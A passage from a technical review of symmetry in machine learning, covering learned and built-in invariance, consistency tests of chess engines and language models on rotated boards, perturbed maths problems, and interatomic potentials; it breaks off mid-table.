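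On unfamiliar images, the features of the trained networks varied much less than those of untrained networks. The features of networks with built-in rotational symmetry varied even less, but this difference was much smaller. Kvinge and colleagues say that learned invariance generalizes mildly.

The ranking changed when Kvinge and colleagues looked at the final probabilities. The untrained networks were the most invariant, followed by those with built-in symmetry and then those trained with augmentation. They suspect that the untrained networks scored well because they hardly responded to their input, like the one in Schlesinger and colleagues' ranking.

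The most favourable result is a theorem in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025). It applies to networks whose layers only multiply by matrices, so the whole network amounts to one matrix *W*. If the training data include every transformed copy of each example and the loss is the mean squared error, the best possible *W* is the same as in a network with built-in invariance. The best network is therefore invariant on every input, including inputs unlike any in training.

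Transforming all the inputs only reorders the augmented data, so *W* and every transformed version of it have the same loss. Because the squared error is convex, the average of these versions cannot have a higher loss than *W*. The average is invariant, and the network can represent it because averaging does not require wider layers. If the training images are varied enough, the average has a strictly lower loss than *W* unless *W* was already invariant.

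Duan and Montúfar also trained a two-layer linear network on 1,000 small images of digits, each in four orientations. The weights that must be equal for the network to be invariant converged to almost the same values. This confirms that training can find the invariant solution, but they did not test the network on a different kind of image.

These results are compatible, because the studies differ in at least three ways that matter.

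- **The kind of function.** A linear function that is invariant on sufficiently varied data is invariant everywhere, but a nonlinear one need not be. For example, *x*³ − *x* gives 0 at both 1 and −1, but 6 at 2 and −6 at −2. Duan and Montúfar say that their result does not generally extend to more complicated networks.
- **The loss.** The mean squared error gives every raw score a target, so all the copies of an image have the same targets. Classifiers like those of Moskalev and colleagues usually train with the cross-entropy loss, which rewards high probabilities for the right class and leaves the raw scores free to differ.
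- **The measure.** The good transfer that Kvinge and colleagues found was in internal features, while the rapid decline that Moskalev and colleagues found was in probabilities. On probabilities, the augmented networks of Kvinge and colleagues did poorly too.

The architecture may also contribute, since a convolutional network reuses local features that a perceptron has to learn separately at each position. Some theoretical results for nonlinear networks are more encouraging. Perin and Deny cite proofs that the combined prediction of many such networks trained on fully augmented data is equivariant even outside the training distribution, though this does not guarantee that any single network is equivariant.

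Studies of internal layers suggest why learned invariance can be fragile. Bruintjes and colleagues trained two versions of a small convolutional network, one on upright digits and one on digits randomly rotated by quarter turns. The two differed noticeably only in their final layers. In earlier layers, both had learned rotated copies of the same features, whether or not the task called for them. Kvinge and colleagues also found that networks trained on augmented data became invariant mainly near the output. Such a network processes the orientations separately and merges them at the end, and the merging can fail on features the network has not learned to combine.

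Augmentation can also take effect in earlier layers. In another experiment by Bruintjes and colleagues, training on randomly cropped photographs made a network more equivariant to shifts from its middle layers onward.

An invariance measured on familiar inputs may not hold on unfamiliar ones, so a test needs inputs that are new in content as well as orientation. It should also check that the model still distinguishes between different inputs.

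### A world model trained on a quarter of the circle

When a symmetry is built into a network, transfer to new orientations does not depend on what the network learns. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* demonstrates this with a simulated block-pushing task. The world model converts each scene into a list of numbers and predicts how an action will change them. The training scenes covered only a 90-degree range of orientations, and for the test, held-out scenes were rotated around the whole circle.

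The study divides the squared prediction error by the error from predicting no change, so a score of 1 means the model is no better than that guess. The equivariant model scored 0.256 at every orientation. An unconstrained baseline with more parameters scored 1.14 inside the wedge and up to 15.70 outside it, a 14-fold increase. Across five training runs, the median increase was 12.7-fold.

The baseline did worse than predicting no change in this version of the task, even inside the wedge, so the comparison is weak. A version that gave the models the exact positions of the agent and the block is fairer. There the baseline's error inside the wedge was 0.017, close to the equivariant model's 0.011, and it still rose 16-fold outside.

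At new orientations, the baseline still predicted the agent's own movement fairly well, but its predictions of the block's rotation became worse than predicting no change. The study attributes this difference to the agent's movement being almost a linear function of the command, which is easy to extrapolate.

As in the similar experiment described earlier, the equivariant model's error could not have varied with rotation. Rotating a scene rotates both the prediction and the correct answer, so the difference between them rotates too and keeps the same length. This is true even of an untrained network, so only the size of the error measures how well the model predicts, and 0.256 is only moderately good.

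The same pattern appeared in recordings of real robot arms, which mostly pointed downwards. The two models were about equally accurate at the original orientations. When the researcher rotated the recorded movements at random, the baseline's error rose about 11-fold and the equivariant model's did not change.

Augmenting the training data with rotations from the whole group removed most of the gap, leaving the baseline's error at new orientations 1.06 to 1.46 times its error at familiar ones. The built-in symmetry helped most when the training data covered only part of the circle.

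Building in a symmetry can also make a model less accurate on familiar orientations. In a simulation of objects that twist one another as they move, the equivariant model, whose layers could not represent the twisting force exactly, had an error of 0.30 on these orientations, compared with 0.07 for an unconstrained model. But when the whole scene was rotated to new orientations, the unconstrained model's error rose about 12-fold, while the equivariant model's stayed the same.

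The error is no longer guaranteed to be flat if the world breaks the symmetry. Suppose a steady wind blows from the west and the model has no information about it. A rotated scene no longer develops as a rotated copy of the original, so the correct answer does not rotate with the prediction. In a three-dimensional version of the task, the researcher broke the world's rotational symmetry by increasing amounts. The equivariant model's error outside its training range rose, but it stayed below the baseline's even when the symmetry was more than 50% broken.

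That comparison favours the equivariant model because it tests both models on orientations absent from their training data. If the training data included every orientation, an unconstrained network could learn the effect of the wind, but the equivariant one could not.

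## Do chess engines and language models treat equivalent problems alike?

Strong chess engines usually give equivalent positions similar scores, with occasional large exceptions. The language models that researchers tested on rotated chessboards in late 2025 rarely did. These failures are easier to detect than to explain, because an engine may have searched too little and a language model may have misread the board.

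### The symmetries of a chess position

Chess suits symmetry testing because its fixed rules let a tester prove which transformations preserve them. It is also one of the few fields in which machines are far stronger than people, so even a grandmaster can't reliably judge an engine's evaluation of a difficult position. Checking that one board is the mirror image of another, however, takes only a beginner's knowledge of chess.

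Pawns and castling limit the symmetries of chess. Pawns move in only one direction. Castling, which moves the king and a rook together, requires the king to be on its starting square on the e-file, the fifth column from the left. A left–right reflection puts the king on the d-file, where it can't castle.

| Transformation | When it is valid | White's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the colours, flip the board top to bottom and change whose turn it is | always, if castling rights swap too | changes sign |
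| Reflect the board left to right | no castling rights | stays the same |
| Rotate the board, or reflect it in any other axis | no castling rights and no pawns | stays the same |

A position with pawns but no castling rights has up to four equivalent forms, including itself. A position without pawns has up to 16, because the tester can apply any of the board's eight rotations and reflections, with or without swapping the colours.

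### Leela Chess Zero

Fluri and colleagues made the original case for consistency checks on superhuman systems. They tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. They allowed 400 search steps per evaluation, enough for superhuman play. The engine scores each position from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to 1, a certain win. If the chance of a draw stays the same, a difference of 0.1 in the score means a difference of 5 percentage points in the chance of winning.

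Two of the four checks use symmetries. The other two compare positions one move apart, adjusting for the change of turn. If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change the position's value. Making the best move shouldn't change it much either.

| Check | Positions | Scores differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
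| Play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the colours | 400,000 | 0.07% | below 0.01% |

In one of the worst published cases, a transformation that should have had no effect changed the engine's estimated winning chances by 69 percentage points. In another, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but its estimate for Black was 0% after that move.

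The 6.1% in the first row is not directly comparable with the other rows. Pawnless positions are rare in master games, so the researchers generated boards at random, with the same four pieces for each side. They also applied seven transformations to each board and recorded the largest difference, whereas the other checks compare only two positions. If they measured each transformed board against the original, the average failure rate for a single transformation could be as low as 0.9%.

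The low rate for colour swaps probably reflects the engine's design. Leela's network receives every board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so swapping the colours hardly changes its input. The symmetry is nearly built in, so passing this check reveals little about what the network learned.

More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. On the recommended-move check, the share of positions with a difference above 0.1 fell from 32.9% with one search step (effectively the network without search) to 2.6% with 400 steps and 0.5% with 3,200. The eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 steps cut the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on how large a difference counted as a failure. Between 100 and 3,200 steps, each doubling of the search removed about 40% of the remaining failures. If that rate continued, reducing the share from 0.5% to 0.01% would take well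 over 100 times more search.

Random sampling also misses many of the worst failures, so Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the boards with the largest discrepancies, then combines and alters them. They tested 50,000 boards with each method, using 1,600 search steps per evaluation. The discrepancy exceeded 0.75 for 0.01% of the random boards and 0.09% of the evolved ones, or about 5 boards compared with 45. The finding that adversarial search found up to nine times more failures comes from this result. Random sampling found more discrepancies above 0.05 (15.0% of boards, compared with 8.9%). The genetic algorithm can show how bad the failures get, but its results don't estimate how often they occur in ordinary play.

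### Stockfish and the limits of search

Stockfish, the other leading open-source engine, is a useful control because its programmers wrote the rules of chess into it, so it can't have learned a false rule about how the pieces move. It still fails symmetry tests. In *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) analysed more than 40,000 positions with Stockfish 15 and found deviations on every relation they tested.

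In 2025, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues reproduced the deviations in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*. They used the original conditions, in which Stockfish searched to a depth of 10 plies, or five moves by each player. All four titled players they interviewed considered that depth too shallow for any use. The original positions also included random arrangements of pieces and checkmate puzzles, so they added 21,000 positions from real games.

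Greater depth and realistic positions together removed most of the violations. For left–right reflections of the real-game positions at depth 20, the violation rate averaged 3.4% over a range of tolerances and was close to zero for tolerances above 30 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn's value). In a further sample of 200 realistic positions, which Stockfish analysed for up to 15 minutes each, the violations stopped beyond some depth for every position.

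Greater depth alone did not eliminate the violations. On the original positions, searching to depth 15 or 20 slightly reduced violations for reflections but increased those for colour swaps by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The result can also depend on the exact depth at which the search stops. In a position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns at depth 20. After a colour swap, the score should have been −0.66, but it was −2.17. The two evaluations agreed within a moderate tolerance at depths 19 and 21 and at every depth from 25 to 30.

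Martin and colleagues traced many of the differences to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. The engine saves time by skipping lines that look worse than one it has already examined, so the moves it examines first affect which ones it examines later. Transforming the board can change where equivalent moves appear in the list of legal moves, and a search of limited depth can then reach a different score.

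To test this explanation, they altered Stockfish to list corresponding moves in the same order on both boards. At depth 10, this eliminated about 95% of the differences on random positions and about two thirds of those on positions from real games. At depth 20, it completely eliminated only about 10% of the differences on random positions and 5% of those on positions from real games, but reduced around half to less than 0.4. Many of the largest remaining differences were in positions where the engine found a forced checkmate on only one board.

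Martin and colleagues call this behaviour a feature, not a bug, because making the move order symmetric would slow the engine down without improving its play. That is reasonable from the standpoint of Stockfish's developers, but the logic of the test still holds, because at least one score must be wrong when equivalent positions receive different scores. The replication does undermine the further inference that an engine with inconsistent scores has a wrong model of the game. An engine can encode the rules perfectly and still misjudge a position because it can't follow every line to the end.

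Fluri and colleagues found further evidence for this by running the same release of Stockfish in two settings, one that evaluates positions with a neural network and one that uses handwritten formulas. To match Leela's strength, Stockfish had to search about 50 times as many positions with the formulas as with the network, and it was then more consistent on most checks. When the researchers cut the formula version's search to the same number of positions as the network version's, it lost this advantage and did much worse than the network version on rotations and reflections.

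Testers can diagnose a failure by repeating the test with several amounts of search. If the discrepancy shrinks steadily as search increases, limited computation is a good explanation. If it persists, they have more reason to suspect the evaluation itself. In Leela's case both causes probably contribute, since the network alone is very inconsistent and search removes most of the inconsistency.

Engines of similar playing strength can also differ in how consistently they evaluate equivalent positions. The researchers matched the strength of Leela and Stockfish with its neural network in at least 1,000 games. Stockfish's evaluations still differed by more than 0.1 on 15.3% of colour swaps, compared with 0.07% for Leela. Part of this gap is an artefact of the scale, because Stockfish assigns scores of −1 and 1 more readily than Leela does.

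### Six language models and a rotated board

An ordinary chess program stores the board and the rules explicitly. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, points out that a language model might not represent them at all. It receives text, and researchers have to run experiments to find out whether it keeps track of the pieces.

The usual text format is Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which lists the board row by row from Black's side. Capital letters stand for White's pieces, small letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. Suppose White has a king on e1 and a rook on a1, and Black has a king on d5. The board is written as

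8/8/8/3k4/8/8/8/R3K3

and after a half turn it becomes

3K3R/8/8/8/4k3/8/8/8

The position has the same value, but White's king is now where the notation usually lists Black's.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six language models 500 pairs of pawnless chess positions related by a half turn of the board. They asked for an evaluation of each position in centipawns and counted a pair as consistent if the two answers were within 300 centipawns of each other, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most consistent, at 10.6% of pairs, and DeepSeek Chat was the least, at 1.6%.

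The result is striking because the tolerance is wide. However, it is weaker evidence about the models' understanding of chess than it seems, and the averages in the table show one reason why.

| Model | Pairs with two ordinary scores | Other pairs | Average gap in the ordinary pairs, in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 366 | 134 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 104 | 396 | 10.5 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 87 | 413 | 7.3 |
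| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 450 | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 452 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 32 | 468 | 10.0 |

The average leaves out the "other pairs", in which the model gave no evaluation for at least one position or returned a score so extreme that it implied a forced checkmate. GPT-5.1 looks worst mainly because it gave ordinary scores for most pairs, so the average includes its failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks best, but its average covers fewer than a tenth of the pairs. Hu and colleagues recommend reporting the outcome of every pair, so the consistent share is the better measure.

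Many of the unanswered questions resulted from misreading. Together, the six models declined to evaluate 1,367 of the 3,000 rotated positions they received, compared with 355 of the originals. Of those 1,367 responses, 1,324 described the position as illegal or impossible, and 818 gave the reason that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour.

This resembles the planetary-orbit network whose input format gave it a distorted map of space. If a language model misplaces the kings, it evaluates a different position, and the test can't show whether it would have judged the right one well. The failure still matters to anyone who relies on the answer, but it is mainly evidence about how the model reads FEN rather than how it evaluates chess.

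Hu and colleagues created the positions by playing random legal moves from the starting position and then removing the pawns, which left boards unlike those in published games. In 223 of the 500 pairs, the symmetry was not exact because the original had castling rights that the rotated copy lacked. The researchers checked that Stockfish's evaluations of the two positions in every pair were within 80 centipawns of each other. Castling is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 300 centipawns, though the check relied on a shallow search.

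The models accepted most of the same boards before rotation, so the lack of pawns can't be the whole explanation. But rotation can also make a position unusual. In 444 of the rotated positions, White's king stood on one of the two rows nearest Black's side, where it seldom is in real games. A better comparison would use endgames with both kings near the middle of the board, so that the original and the rotated copy look equally ordinary.

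Left–right reflections, which reverse each row but keep the rows in order, caused far fewer inconsistencies. DeepSeek Chat was consistent on 76.0% of the reflected pairs, and GPT-5.1 on 73.2%. This fits the idea that the models depend on the usual layout of the notation, but the two sets contained different kinds of positions, so the layout may not explain the whole difference.

Each model evaluated each input only once, so the study can't separate broken symmetry from variation between runs. To get a rough idea of that variation, we can look at another test, in which Hu and colleagues described 500 positions both in FEN and as a plain-English list of pieces containing the same information. GPT-5.1's two evaluations were within 300 centipawns of each other for 97.4% of these positions. Random variation would have affected this comparison too, so it probably doesn't explain why the same model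 was consistent on only 14 of the 500 rotated pairs. This isn't conclusive, because the positions in the two-format test came from the openings of real games, where evaluations are usually close to zero and agreement is easier.

Finally, five of the six models answered without first generating a chain of reasoning. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also failed, but isolating the effect of reasoning would require running the same model with and without it.

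### Newer models on unfamiliar boards

Language models have become much better at chess. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, estimated ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with about 2730 for the median grandmaster on the same online scale. A model with such a rating must keep track of the pieces well in ordinary games, so the 10.6% figure may be out of date. However, the rating doesn't show how the model would handle a rotated board.

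Evidence from other unfamiliar positions gives reason for caution. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) asked models for the best move in well-known openings, in positions reached by random moves, and in positions with pieces placed at random. The study relies on the same idea as a symmetry test, that the rules don't depend on how familiar the board looks, although it doesn't test symmetry itself.

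| Model, with the least reasoning available | Illegal moves in known openings | After random moves | With randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Some of Claude's errors were formatting errors, since 14.4% of its answers weren't valid chess notation. Still, the pattern suggests that some failures on rotated boards would occur on any strange board.

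When Pleiss and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to moderate, its average loss per move in positions with randomly placed pieces fell by 65%. The loss was still about 299 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop.

Reasoning could also change what a symmetry test measures. A model that writes out its reasoning could rotate an unfamiliar board back to its usual orientation before evaluating it. It would then pass the test even if its immediate judgements were as inconsistent as those of the 2025 models. That would be a legitimate way to use the symmetry, but a tester who wants to know whether the consistency comes from the model's immediate judgements or its reasoning should run the model with and without reasoning.

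The closest 2026 counterpart to the rotation experiment uses Go, where applying any of the eight rotations and reflections of the board to any position gives an equivalent one. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave language models local problems in which one side must save or capture a group of stones. They transformed each problem, then mapped the model's answer back to the original board for comparison.

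| Transformation | Same answer as on the original board | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.7% |
| Half turn | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Left–right reflection | 64.4% | 31.1% |
| Swap of colours | 77.8% | 28.9% |

The models had to choose one of four moves, so two independent random guesses would agree 25% of the time. The models' answers agreed much more often than that but were far from consistent. These results are rough because each model received only ten problems. Accuracy was higher on the rotated boards than on the originals, which is more likely to be chance than a real advantage. The prompt asked for only a letter, so the experiment is weak evidence about what the models can do when they reason at length.

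Bypassing the text is one way to separate how well a language model reads a position from how well it judges it. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to Leela's neural network, which receives the board directly. They also gave each of the 64 squares its own symbol in the language model's vocabulary, because the standard vocabulary split the squares' names inconsistently. The combined system reached an estimated rating of 2697. If it treated rotated boards consistently and a text-only model did not, that would suggest the notation was the main obstacle. Inconsistent results would be harder to interpret, because Leela's network doesn't treat rotated boards alike either.

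### Names, numbers and order in written problems

Problems written in ordinary language have looser symmetries than board games. Researchers have tested language models by changing the names or numbers in a mathematics problem, reordering its premises or answer options, and asking for a known fact in reverse. Only some of these changes leave the problem equally difficult.

| Change | Correct answer | Effect on difficulty |
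|---|---|---|
| Replace the names | the same | usually none |
| Replace the numbers | changes, but follows from the same method | larger numbers make the arithmetic harder |
| Reorder the premises | the same, if the order carries no meaning | the reader may have to keep more in mind |
| Reorder the answer options | the same option with a new letter | usually none |
| Ask for a fact in reverse | the other half of the same fact | one direction may be much better known |

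Changing the names is the cleanest of these tests. If Anna has three apples and buys four more, the total is the same if her name is Priya. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into templates and generated many versions of each. The language models they tested were fairly robust to new names but became less accurate when the numbers changed.

A model can lose accuracy when a problem's numbers change even if it hadn't memorized the original problem. Suppose a model always chooses the right method for a problem with four additions, and gets each addition right 99% of the time with small numbers and 95% of the time with large ones. It will solve 0.99⁴ ≈ 96% of the problems with small numbers and 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of those with large ones. The 15-point drop comes entirely from arithmetic errors. A fair test keeps the numbers about the same size,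 or measures the model's arithmetic separately.

Reordered premises raise a similar difficulty. Xinyun Chen and colleagues reported in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, also from 2024, that shuffling the premises of a logic problem could lower accuracy by more than 30%. The models did best when the premises appeared in the order the solution needed them. Since the conclusion follows from the premises in any order, a changed answer is an error. But people also find a jumbled argument harder to follow, so the error may reflect limited working memory rather than a misunderstanding of logic.

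Reversal is the least like a symmetry. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described what they called the reversal curse. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity child when given the parent only 33% of the time. Both questions draw on the same fact, but text about a celebrity is far more common than text about the celebrity's parent. The researchers also trained models on invented facts, where they could control the order in which each fact was stated, and found the same failure. The failure concerns facts that a model has to recall from training, since models could usually reverse a fact given in the prompt.

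Forecasting questions allow similar checks before anyone knows the answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of future events and found that rewording a question changed the answer by more than 20 percentage points in 12.5% of cases. Repeating identical questions showed that randomness explained less than a fifth of these large changes. The probabilities GPT-4 gave for an event happening and not happening added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of cases.

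Training or prompting a model to pass one check may not help with others. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its opposite, failures on opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. They also told it to convert each question to a standard wording before answering, which should have made the reworded versions identical. This didn't help, partly because the model didn't always produce the same standard wording.

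These experiments used models that are now several generations old, most of which did not reason at length before answering. Results for reasoning models depend heavily on what the researchers changed. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues altered difficult competition problems in two ways. The simple changes left the original solution method intact, while the hard changes kept the wording similar but made that method fail. On the hard versions, the accuracy of o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, fell by about 16 percentage points.

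The hard changes alter the mathematics, not just its presentation, so they are not symmetries. A model that applied the old method to the new problem was not sensitive enough to a difference that mattered, which is the opposite of the failure on the rotated chessboards.

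## Do models of atoms need exact symmetry to get the physics right?

For most purposes, models of atoms do not need exact symmetry. Models that respect rotational symmetry only approximately can match exactly symmetric ones on leading benchmarks, and correcting the remaining asymmetry barely changes their simulations of liquid water. But the asymmetry does visibly affect results for isolated molecules and some highly symmetric crystals.

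### From atomic positions to energies and forces

A machine-learned interatomic potential predicts the energy of a set of atoms from their positions and chemical elements. The energy determines the forces on the atoms, which determine how the atoms move, so the potential acts as a world model of matter at the atomic scale. Developers train potentials on quantum-mechanical calculations, which are accurate but too slow for large systems or long simulations.

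The force on an atom is the rate at which the energy falls as the atom moves:

*F* = −∂*E*/∂*r*

A potential can compute forces by differentiating its energy or predict them directly as an extra output. Direct prediction is two to three times faster, according to *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026). But directly predicted forces may not derive from any energy function, so a simulation that uses them may fail to conserve energy. Many potentials also predict the stress in a crystal, which shows how the crystal tends to stretch or shear.

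Moving an isolated group of atoms, rotating it, inverting it through a point or swapping two identical atoms leaves its energy unchanged. Most potentials have all these symmetries built in, but building in rotational symmetry takes a lot of computation. An equivariant network has to carry internal features that turn with the molecule and combine them using special products. Shen and colleagues cite findings that such networks can be 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary ones, partly because programmers have spent less effort optimizing code for equivariant networks.

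Some recent models therefore drop built-in rotational symmetry and train on randomly rotated structures instead. Bigi and colleagues scaled up one such model, the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), to 730 million parameters. On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable crystals, it scored 0.924 on a measure that accounts for both missed crystals and false alarms. The best equivariant model in their comparison scored 0.925. PET needed more passes through the training data than published equivariant models, but each pass took less compute.

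### Which symmetries can a network learn from examples?

Bigi and colleagues estimate how many transformed copies of a structure a network would have to see to learn each symmetry. They assume the energy can change substantially when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström (Å), roughly a tenth of a chemical bond's length, so the copies must be about that close together.

| Symmetry | Calculation | Copies needed |
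|---|---|---|
| Inversion | the original and one inverted copy | 2 |
| Rotation | area of a sphere of radius 4 Å, divided by (0.1 Å)² | about 20,000 |
| Translation within a repeating cell 10 Å wide | (10 / 0.1)³ | 1,000,000 |
| Permutation of 30 neighbouring atoms | 30! | about 2.7 × 10³² |

Data augmentation can't feasibly cover all permutations of the atoms, or all translations in unbounded space, which would need infinitely many copies. Both symmetries are easy to build into a network. If it takes as input only the positions of atoms relative to their neighbours, its output can't depend on where the whole structure sits, and a sum over neighbours doesn't depend on how they are numbered.

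The figure for rotation is a rough estimate, because it counts the directions in which the farthest relevant atom can point but leaves out rotations of the other atoms about that direction. Including them would multiply the estimate by about 250, to around five million, which is more than the figure for translation. Real networks need far fewer copies of each structure, because a large data set contains similar arrangements of atoms in many orientations.

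### How fast do networks learn rotation?

Shen and colleagues tracked three networks without full built-in rotational symmetry. EScAIP predicts forces on atoms, Proteína generates protein structures, and VoxMol removes noise from three-dimensional images of molecules. In each case, equivariance error fell to 2% or less of the held-out loss within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. Proteína took about as many steps with 200 training proteins as with 225,000.

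The models learned symmetry quickly because it was an easier problem than the main task. Shen and colleagues compared condition numbers, which measure how unevenly a loss curves in different directions and so how hard it is to minimize. The symmetry part of the loss had a condition number about 10 times lower than the rest in VoxMol, 100 times lower in Proteína and 1,000 times lower in EScAIP.

EScAIP had much less to learn about symmetry than the other two networks, because its internal features are rotation-invariant by design and only its last layer can break the symmetry. That layer multiplies the *x*, *y* and *z* parts of the vectors between atoms by three separately learned sets of weights, and the forces are equivariant if the three sets are equal. The other two networks' shares rose above 2%. VoxMol's share rose to between 5% and 10% after 50,000 steps, because its other errors kept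 falling faster than its symmetry error. After a million steps, Proteína's share was as high as 6% at one stage of the generation process.

These are shares of the squared error, which makes them look small. A 2% share means the typical symmetry error is √0.02, or about 14%, of the typical total error. Domina and colleagues compared unsquared errors in a PET model trained on a diverse set of materials and molecules. The median ratio of equivariance error to total error was 10% for energy, 31% for directly predicted forces and 26% for directly predicted stress. Squared, these ratios are roughly 1%, 10% and 7%, so by this measure the force and stress predictions were less symmetric than the 2% figure suggests.

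A low equivariance error can also mean that a model has learned nothing. Early in training, PET's stress predictions were trivially symmetric because they were close to zero. In another experiment, Domina and colleagues trained PET to predict only the finest angular detail of the electron density around atoms. Its accuracy did not improve over 2,000 passes through the data, but its equivariance error kept falling because its predictions were shrinking towards zero. Comparing the size of the predictions with the size of the correct answers showed the problem. The network succeeded once the researchers gave it a more detailed description of the directions between atoms.

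Even inversion, which requires only one extra copy, can be hard to learn when the output has to change sign. Domina and colleagues defined a measure of a small molecule's handedness that changes sign in the mirror image. PET made no progress on it for about 120 passes through the data, then improved rapidly. The network has to combine at least three directions to represent handedness, and its internal features contained almost no such combinations at the start.

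### Effects on simulated water, crystals and spectra

A potential that gives a molecule different energies in different orientations also exerts a false torque on it, because torque is the rate at which energy changes with angle. Suppose the predicted energy is 2 millielectronvolts (meV) lower when a molecule points up than when it points down. At room temperature the thermal energy is about 26 meV, so the simulated molecule will point up exp(2/26) ≈ 1.08 times as often as down, whereas a real one would point each way equally often.

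In *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024) trained PET on 1,593 configurations of bulk water, randomly reorienting each one in every pass through the data, and then simulated a single water molecule in a vacuum. No external torque acted on the molecule, so its angular momentum should have stayed constant. Instead, a false torque made the direction of the angular momentum drift slowly in a circle. Some orientations of the molecule were also more likely than others, though the energy differences were only a fraction of the thermal energy.

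The single molecule was a severe test because the model was trained only on molecules surrounded by others. In a simulation of 512 molecules of liquid water, the orientations were almost perfectly uniform. Correcting the asymmetry made no difference, within statistical error, to how neighbouring molecules were arranged or how fast molecules moved and turned.

The result was similar for ice, where tiny energy differences matter. The team compared nine arrangements of hydrogen atoms whose energies differ by about 0.3 meV per molecule. The model's asymmetry changed the relative energies by about 0.02 meV.

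In these tests, the correction was to replace each output at inference (when the trained model is in use) with an estimate of its orbit mean. Langer and colleagues averaged over a grid of 36 rotations and inverted rotations, which reduced the single molecule's orientation preference to the level of statistical noise. A finite grid leaves some asymmetry, and running the model 36 times takes a lot of compute. They reduced the compute by using the plain model for most time steps and the average only every tenth step, which worked because the symmetry error changed slowly. Another method, which needs less compute, is to give the whole system a new random orientation before each step. Any false preference then averages out over time. This adds a little noise to the forces, which the simulation's temperature control can absorb.

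Crystals are more sensitive to small asymmetries, because symmetry can hold an unstable structure in place. Titanium atoms can form a body-centred cubic crystal, which is stable only at high temperature. In a calculation without thermal motion, the crystal is unstable, but an exactly symmetric potential predicts no force in any direction, so the structure doesn't change. When Bigi and colleagues used PET to relax the crystal, the small asymmetry in its predicted stress made the crystal collapse into a different structure, close to face-centred cubic. Averaging over rotations only delayed the collapse, but removing the force components that break the crystal's symmetry prevented it.

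The collapse isn't entirely a fault, since the original structure really is unstable. But it could mislead software that classifies crystals automatically. Bigi and colleagues relaxed 256,963 crystal structures and checked how many kept their original symmetry.

| Forces used | Kept, tolerance 0.01 Å | Kept, tolerance 0.1 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Derived from the energy | 70% | 88% |
| Predicted directly | 16% | 81% |

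The gap between the columns shows that most of the symmetries lost with direct forces were lost to small distortions, which a looser tolerance ignores. Averaging over rotations raised the 16% to 77%. The difference between the rows suggests that, for this purpose, deriving forces from an energy helps as much as correcting the rotations.

*Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, by Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), extends the evidence to infrared and Raman spectra, which chemists use to identify molecules from their vibrations. The researchers trained PET models to predict how molecules respond to electric fields, then used the predictions to compute spectra for 7,184 molecules. The average score was between 0.994 and 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match with the quantum-mechanical reference.

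The few bad spectra depended much more on the molecule's orientation than the good ones did. In the bad spectra, orientation also tended to affect the least accurate peaks most. The strong peak furthest from its reference value was among the three most orientation-sensitive peaks in 44 of 61 infrared spectra, compared with 14 expected by chance, and in 105 of 126 Raman spectra, compared with 57 expected by chance.

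Averaging over 24 orientations noticeably improved the spectrum of only one molecule. Another molecule's score ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on orientation, yet averaging brought its spectrum no closer to the reference. Abbott and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry is probably a symptom of chemistry the model has not learned well, such as groups of atoms that were rare in training. This makes it a useful warning sign even where it does little harm, because a user can measure it without knowing the correct spectrum.

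All these simulation results are for PET and come from the laboratory at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne that developed it. Approximate symmetry also causes larger errors for some outputs than for others. When Abbott and colleagues predicted electron densities, the equivariance error for the finest angular details was at least half as large as the error that remained after averaging over rotations.

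### A certificate for 64 potentials

PET looks much worse in an outside assessment. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested 64 pretrained potentials against rules that the exact energy must obey for any substance. The 14 probes fall into four families.

| Family | Probes | Example |
|---|---|---|
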